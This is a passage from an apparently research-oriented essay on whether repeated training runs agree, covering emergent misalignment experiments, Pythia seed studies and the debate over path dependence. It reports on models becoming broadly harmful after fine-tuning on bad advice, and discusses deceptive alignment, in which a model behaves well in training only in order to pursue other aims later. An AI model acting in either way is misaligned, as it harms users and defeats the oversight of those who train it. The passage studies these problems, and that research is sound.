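Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) tested whether the form of the training data matters when the content stays the same. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a user asked for a function and the model put the same bad advice inside it. They also turned insecure code into answers to someone asking for help. Across the models and datasets they tried, the code format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 percent.

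They attribute this to how similar the test questions are to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activations for each test question and measured how far these were from the average activations for the training questions. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73, though they averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which smooths out much of the variation between single questions. Test questions are usually phrased as ordinary requests, which are closer to advice than to code.

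Li and colleagues also question whether emergent misalignment is a single phenomenon. Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful datasets shift in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues found this for medical and financial advice (a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but not for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Two models can therefore show the same broad behavior for different internal reasons, which counting misaligned runs would not reveal.

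An incidental feature of the data can also produce a result that would be consistent across seeds. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model became misaligned in the first stage, recovered after about 40 examples of good advice, and stayed aligned through the third stage. Its apparent resistance to the second round of bad advice depended on the good answers being much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the third stage made the model misaligned again. More seeds would not have exposed the problem, because every run would have trained on the same long answers.

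### Changing what the runs share

To find out why runs agree, a researcher has to change something the runs share. The changes below would help explain both the BERT passives and emergent misalignment.

| What to change | For the BERT passives | For emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Fine-tune each of the 25 MultiBERTs on MNLI | Fine-tune models from different pretraining seeds |
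| Architecture | Use a different design with the same pretraining text | Use a different design with the same pretraining text |
| Data | Add correctly labeled passives | Keep the harmful content but change its format and length |
| Objective | Penalize the mistake and see whether the loss on MNLI rises | Penalize harmful answers to unrelated questions and see whether the loss on the narrow task rises |

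If the behavior disappears when only the architecture changes, as the preference for the first auxiliary did when researchers added attention to GRUs, the objective alone did not require it. The same is true if it disappears with a new starting model, provided that the new runs reach an equally low loss. If the behavior survives, the researcher can rule out only the features that changed. For instance, if all 25 MultiBERTs failed on passives, the cause could still be BERT's architecture, the pretraining text, or MNLI.

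Changing the training data is harder to interpret because it also changes the objective, which is the loss on those data. For instance, if BERT succeeded on passives after correctly labeled ones were added, that would show only that it can learn them. Replacing "can" with "does" was a better test of what the data contribute, because both rules still fit every training question.

The most direct way to test whether training required the behavior is to change the objective. The test in the last row of the table adds a penalty, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT's grammatical attention, but applies it to answers that the original training never scored. If a model can avoid the penalty without increasing its original loss, training did not require the behavior, even if every run without the penalty produced it.

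These comparisons need several seeds under each condition, but not very many if the result is clear. Suppose that all of $n$ original runs show the behavior and all of $n$ changed runs lack it. If the change had no effect, every way of dividing the $2n$ runs into two equal groups would be equally likely, so the chance of this exact division would be

$$\frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

If the training condition has no effect on a behavior, the chance that every run under one specified condition scores higher than every run under the other is 17 percent with two runs per condition, 5 percent with three, and 0.4 percent with five. Ten runs split evenly between two architectures can therefore provide more evidence about why a behavior is universal than another hundred runs of the original architecture.

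## Applying the test to large language models

A researcher can train a small network ten times in an afternoon, but developers usually train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, only once. That single run gives one value for each behavior and doesn't show how much the value varies across seeds. Repeated runs are rare even for much smaller models. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of ways to clean web text for pretraining, measures variation between seeds only at its smallest model size, 400 million parameters, and calls this common practice. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers seldom compare seeds even when they only fine-tune a large model, because that is expensive too. Someone studying a frontier model therefore has to rely on repeated runs of smaller models or partial reruns of the large one.

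### Fifty pretraining runs

Much of the public evidence on repeated pretraining comes from Pythia, a family of language models with openly available training data and checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the training text. Compute is roughly proportional to a model's size times the amount of text, so the 45 new runs together used about half the compute of training the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, once.

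Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that language modeling is "largely stable." At each size, nearly all seeds had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Individual answers were less stable. To compare them, the team used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two runs would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two runs give the same answer and $p_e$ is how often they would by chance. By the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. If each question has four options and the runs choose them equally often, $p_e$ is 25 percent, so two runs give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. So runs with nearly equal scores can disagree on more than a third of the questions. Some of this disagreement probably arises because the test is oversensitive, since small models must often assign almost equal probabilities to two options.

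Measures of gender bias also varied considerably from seed to seed. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small, unreliable tests caused this more than real differences in bias. They could be right about these tests, but gender bias in the MultiBERTs did depend on the pretraining seed.

Larger models show a similar contrast between averages and particulars. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight training runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights changed. Loss on Wikipedia text varied much less, as did scores on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages.

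*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests the effect of training models on artificial sequences before ordinary text, using three seeds. The extra stage raised the average benchmark score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher with only one seed could have reported that the extra stage helps grammar or that it hurts, depending on the seed.

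### Four phases of agreement

Multiple-choice answers show only which option a model ranks first. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that Pythia models assign to the next token. If two runs assign probabilities $p$ and $q$ after a context $c$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

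$$D(c)=\sum_w p(w\mid c)\,\log\frac{p(w\mid c)}{q(w\mid c)},$$

where the sum covers every possible next token $w$. It is zero if the two runs make identical predictions, and it grows as they differ. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They used five of the ten seeds at each size and found four phases.

| Training steps | What the models are learning | Difference between seeds |
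|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, whatever the context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the context | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 to the end | How to use the context better | Falls slowly in larger models, but hardly at all in the smallest |

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the runs moved closer to the real distribution of text while moving further from one another. This is possible because they can improve by different amounts on different tokens. Suppose the right word has a true probability of 90 percent and two runs both start at 10 percent, so the divergence between them is zero. If one run then reaches 80 percent and the other reaches 60 percent, both have improved, but the divergence has risen to about 0.09 (using natural logarithms).

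In the last phase, runs of larger models converged faster than runs of smaller ones. Runs of the smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. The trend among larger models gives some reason to hope that frontier models would agree from run to run, but the largest model tested had only 410 million parameters.

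Even at that size, agreement was uneven. Runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the," but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. In a list of sample tokens, the divergence was about 0.01 for "ptions," which usually completes a word, about 0.41 for a typical token, and 2.87 for "LEY."

### What agreement on ordinary text leaves open

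The average divergence between runs over ordinary text is a poor measure of how much they differ in a behavior that rarely comes up in such text. Suppose one context in 10,000 gives a model the chance to do something odd, and one run does it 99 percent of the time while another does it 1 percent of the time. The divergence in that context is about 4.5, but it adds only 0.00045 to the average, about a thousandth of the divergence on a typical token. An out-of-distribution behavior may add exactly zero, because the text contains no context where it could occur.

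Small differences between runs also add up over a long answer. The divergence between two runs' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers that the first run writes. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over a 500-token answer, which is large enough for the two runs to give very different kinds of answer.

A researcher can make better use of the same measure by calculating it on the prompts that matter. If the divergence over whole answers to a prompt is $D$, in natural logarithms, then the probabilities that the two runs show any given behavior in response to it satisfy

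$$|P_1-P_2|\leq\sqrt{D/2}.$$

When $D$ is 0.02, the probabilities can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. This holds for any behavior, including ones the researcher hasn't thought to test, but only on that prompt.

### The dispute over path dependence

AI alignment researchers have debated how much repeated training runs of advanced models would differ. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. They describe the extremes of high and low path dependence and are mostly agnostic about which is closer to the truth.

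| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with different seeds | Can generalize very differently | Generalize alike |
| A checkpoint from mid-training | Is a good guide to the final model | Can mislead, since later training may replace what came earlier |
| A similar model from another laboratory | May behave differently because of small changes to training | Probably behaves the same |

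Hubinger is particularly worried about a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later. If path dependence is high, some runs might produce such a model and others might not, but if it is low, nearly every run should turn out the same way, whether good or bad.

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger cites the hundred fine-tuned BERT models as evidence for high path dependence, along with reinforcement-learning agents that sometimes learn a task and sometimes fail under the same setup. For low path dependence, he cites networks that first memorize arithmetic problems and eventually all find the exact method. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared the probability that gradient descent finds a particular solution with the probability of getting it by drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the data. The two probabilities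 were similar, which suggests that training's route matters little. Hubinger leans slightly toward low path dependence.

He also uses an example much like the red squares and blue circles, and says that networks always learn color. That may be true of the networks he has in mind, but for the maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained, an apparent preference for color depended on the seed.

In a comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's post, Neel Nanda adds induction heads to the evidence for low path dependence. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict that the same token will follow it again. They form suddenly, at about the same point in training, in models of many sizes and several designs.

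But training rewarded induction heads much more than it rewarded the behavior that varied in BERT. Text constantly repeats itself, so a model that can't copy earlier patterns will have a higher loss. If a low loss nearly requires induction heads, every run should develop them even if training is highly path dependent. Training on MNLI hardly rewarded the right answer on subject-object swaps, so BERT's answers on them could vary between runs without affecting its MNLI score. We would expect both results if runs share the behaviors that lower the loss a good deal and may differ in the rest.

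Another commenter proposes almost exactly this, with low path dependence for loss and moderate to high path dependence for particular representations and behaviors. Robert Kirk doubts that one answer covers all training processes, and Hubinger agrees. Kirk also points out that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high path dependence, because it requires showing that two models behave alike on essentially all inputs, while a single clear difference is enough to show high path dependence.

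Varying only the seed may also miss outcomes that a small change in the training procedure would produce. One commenter trained a small network for about 100 steps with a penalty on the size of its weights, then removed the penalty. The network kept an unusual decision boundary for at least 5,000 more steps, and training without the penalty from the start did not produce that boundary. The commenter argues that nearly every seed could lead to one outcome while a simple early intervention leads to another. If the second outcome had a chance of one in $10^{15}$ under ordinary training, no feasible number of reruns would reveal it. A narrow spread across seeds is therefore weak evidence that another laboratory, using a slightly different procedure, would get the same behavior.

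### What later runs did to the predictions

Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether a finished model's earlier checkpoints or a different run is the better guide to it. PolyPythias partly answers this. Up to about step 10,000 of 143,000, a model's answers agreed with its final answers at a $\kappa$ of about 0.5, the same level at which different seeds agreed with each other late in training. After that, agreement with the final answers kept rising, but agreement between seeds did not. Once training is well under way, a checkpoint of the same run is therefore a better guide to individual answers than another run is, as the high view predicts. Another run at the same stage is still a very good guide to average accuracy, as the low view predicts.

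The course of learning is also fairly consistent. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four runs of a small language model passed through the same stages at slightly different times. The researchers examined only one run closely and can't explain the other differences between the runs.

Training doesn't seem to erase every trace of a model's starting point. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a statistical fingerprint that comes from a model's initial weights and survives training, even when two runs see the same data in the same order. But the fingerprint needn't affect anything a user would notice. It may be a byproduct of the initial weights that nothing in training selected against.

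Kirk makes a more specific prediction in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post he says he wrote in about two hours. He conjectures that fine-tuned models will vary if their pretrained model was far from convergence and agree if it was close. He reasons that a well-trained model already has one set of features that is clearly the most useful for the new task, so every fine-tuning run will use it. He predicts that fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla or LLaMA, which had more training for their size, will be more consistent than those of GPT-3 or PaLM.

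His evidence is mostly about averaging weights. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa and T5, which had long pretraining, can generally be averaged without a rise in loss, while averaging copies of BERT often raises it. One study he cites also found that later RoBERTa checkpoints were more likely to produce fine-tuned models that average well, though each experiment used only one pair of models.

It is doubtful that models behave similarly just because they mix easily. RoBERTa's accuracy varied far more on HANS than on MNLI, and even in BERT most of the variation on HANS was within the larger basin. Fine-tuned copies of a modern model also varied widely in the Greek reasoning experiments, which is some evidence against the conjecture.

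None of these results tests Kirk's claim directly, because the claim is about how more pretraining compares with less. The PolyPythias checkpoints would allow a direct test with fairly little compute. A researcher could take an early, a middle and a late checkpoint from each pretraining run, fine-tune each with ten seeds, and compare the spread at equal fine-tuning loss. If Kirk is right, the spread should be smaller for later checkpoints.

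### Repeating only the fine-tuning

The cheapest partial rerun of a large model repeats its last stage. Many researchers use LoRA, a method that freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries than $W$. In the Greek experiments, the seed set only the starting values of $A$ and the order of the data. In standard LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so every run begins with the same outputs whatever the seed.

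If all these runs show an odd behavior, the cause may be the one pretrained model they share, so the agreement doesn't establish that the fine-tuning objective requires the behavior. In Yang and Park's task, the pretrained model mattered more than the fine-tuning seed.

Disagreement among fine-tuned copies is more informative than agreement. If one copy lacks the behavior but reaches an equally low loss, that is evidence that neither the fine-tuning objective nor the training procedure as a whole requires the behavior, because the whole procedure could have produced any of the copies.

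Researchers often can't repeat a developer's fine-tuning exactly, so it's also worth checking that the reruns resemble the original model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* describes fine-tuning models again on their original instruction data with three seeds, then comparing the average and majority results with the biases of the original models. If none of the reruns shows the behavior that prompted the investigation, the reason may be that the new procedure differs too much from the old one, rather than the change of seed.

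### Branching from a checkpoint

A developer with saved checkpoints can restart pretraining partway through and shuffle the remaining data differently in each branch. If the branches start after a fraction $f$ of the run, $n$ of them take as much compute as $n(1-f)$ full runs. Five branches from the 90 percent mark take the compute of half a run, while five from the 10 percent mark take that of four and a half.

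Branches that take little compute to train leave almost everything fixed. In the Pythia models, the seeds diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, within the first 1.4 percent of training, so even branches started 10 percent of the way through training would share that whole period. Late branches are also more likely to agree because many training procedures, including Pythia's, lower the learning rate toward the end, so the weights can no longer move far.

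If every branch shows a behavior, a researcher may wrongly conclude that any run would have developed it, when the agreement could come from the branches' shared start. For example, *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained a model on symbolic derivations, transferred its main layers to a language model, and continued from there with three seeds for 10 billion tokens each. The three models had very similar patterns of resemblance between their layers. This shows that the result is stable for that set of transferred layers, but a new set might have led to a different pattern.

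Branching works better for finding out when a behavior became fixed. If only some branches from the 20 percent mark show the behavior, but branches from the 40 percent mark all have the same outcome, that outcome was probably fixed between those two points. The *E. coli* researchers used their frozen samples similarly. As with fine-tuning, one branch that lacks the behavior but has an equally low loss is enough to show that the behavior isn't needed to reach that loss.

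### Small models trained by the same recipe

Training small models from scratch lets every random choice vary, which avoids the problem of runs sharing a starting point. The data, objective and general design stay fixed. But the researcher wants to know about a larger model, and the spread across seeds can grow or shrink with model size.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) gives average benchmark scores for models trained on two datasets with three seeds each. The standard deviations across seeds on the two datasets were 0.56 and 0.41 points for the 1.34-billion-parameter models, but only 0.03 and 0.09 points for the 3.33-billion-parameter models. The variance ratios are about 350 and 21, both above the 19 needed for significance with three runs per group. Someone who used the smaller models to estimate the noise in the larger ones would have greatly overestimated it.

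PolyPythias provides an example in the opposite direction. Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs had sudden loss spikes and abnormal accuracy, but none of the 40 smaller runs did. If size made no difference, the chance that both of these runs would be of the largest size is about 4 percent. A researcher who tested only models up to 160 million parameters would have underestimated the recipe's risk of instability.

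Van der Wal and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from small models. They used statistics of the weights to sort each run's checkpoints into five states, then tried to predict each 410-million-parameter run's score from the time it spent in each state. States defined on the smallest model explained only 18 percent of the variance in scores, but those defined on the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models explained at least 96 percent. However, most of that variance seems to come from one very poor run, so the method may do little more than detect runs that have gone badly wrong. It also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict scores reliably.

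Small models may not show the behavior at all. Emergent misalignment was generally stronger in larger models, so its absence in ten small models would be weak evidence about a large one. A spread that depends on size, like the clusters Zhao and colleagues found, may not persist in larger models.

For the same reason, disagreement among small models is less decisive than disagreement among branches or fine-tuned copies of the large one. A small model without the behavior may match the loss of other small models, but the large model's loss is lower, and reaching it might require the behavior. A researcher who wants to extrapolate should train at least five runs at each of several sizes and check whether both the average and the spread change steadily with size. If they do, the researcher can test the prediction on a few early branches of the large model.
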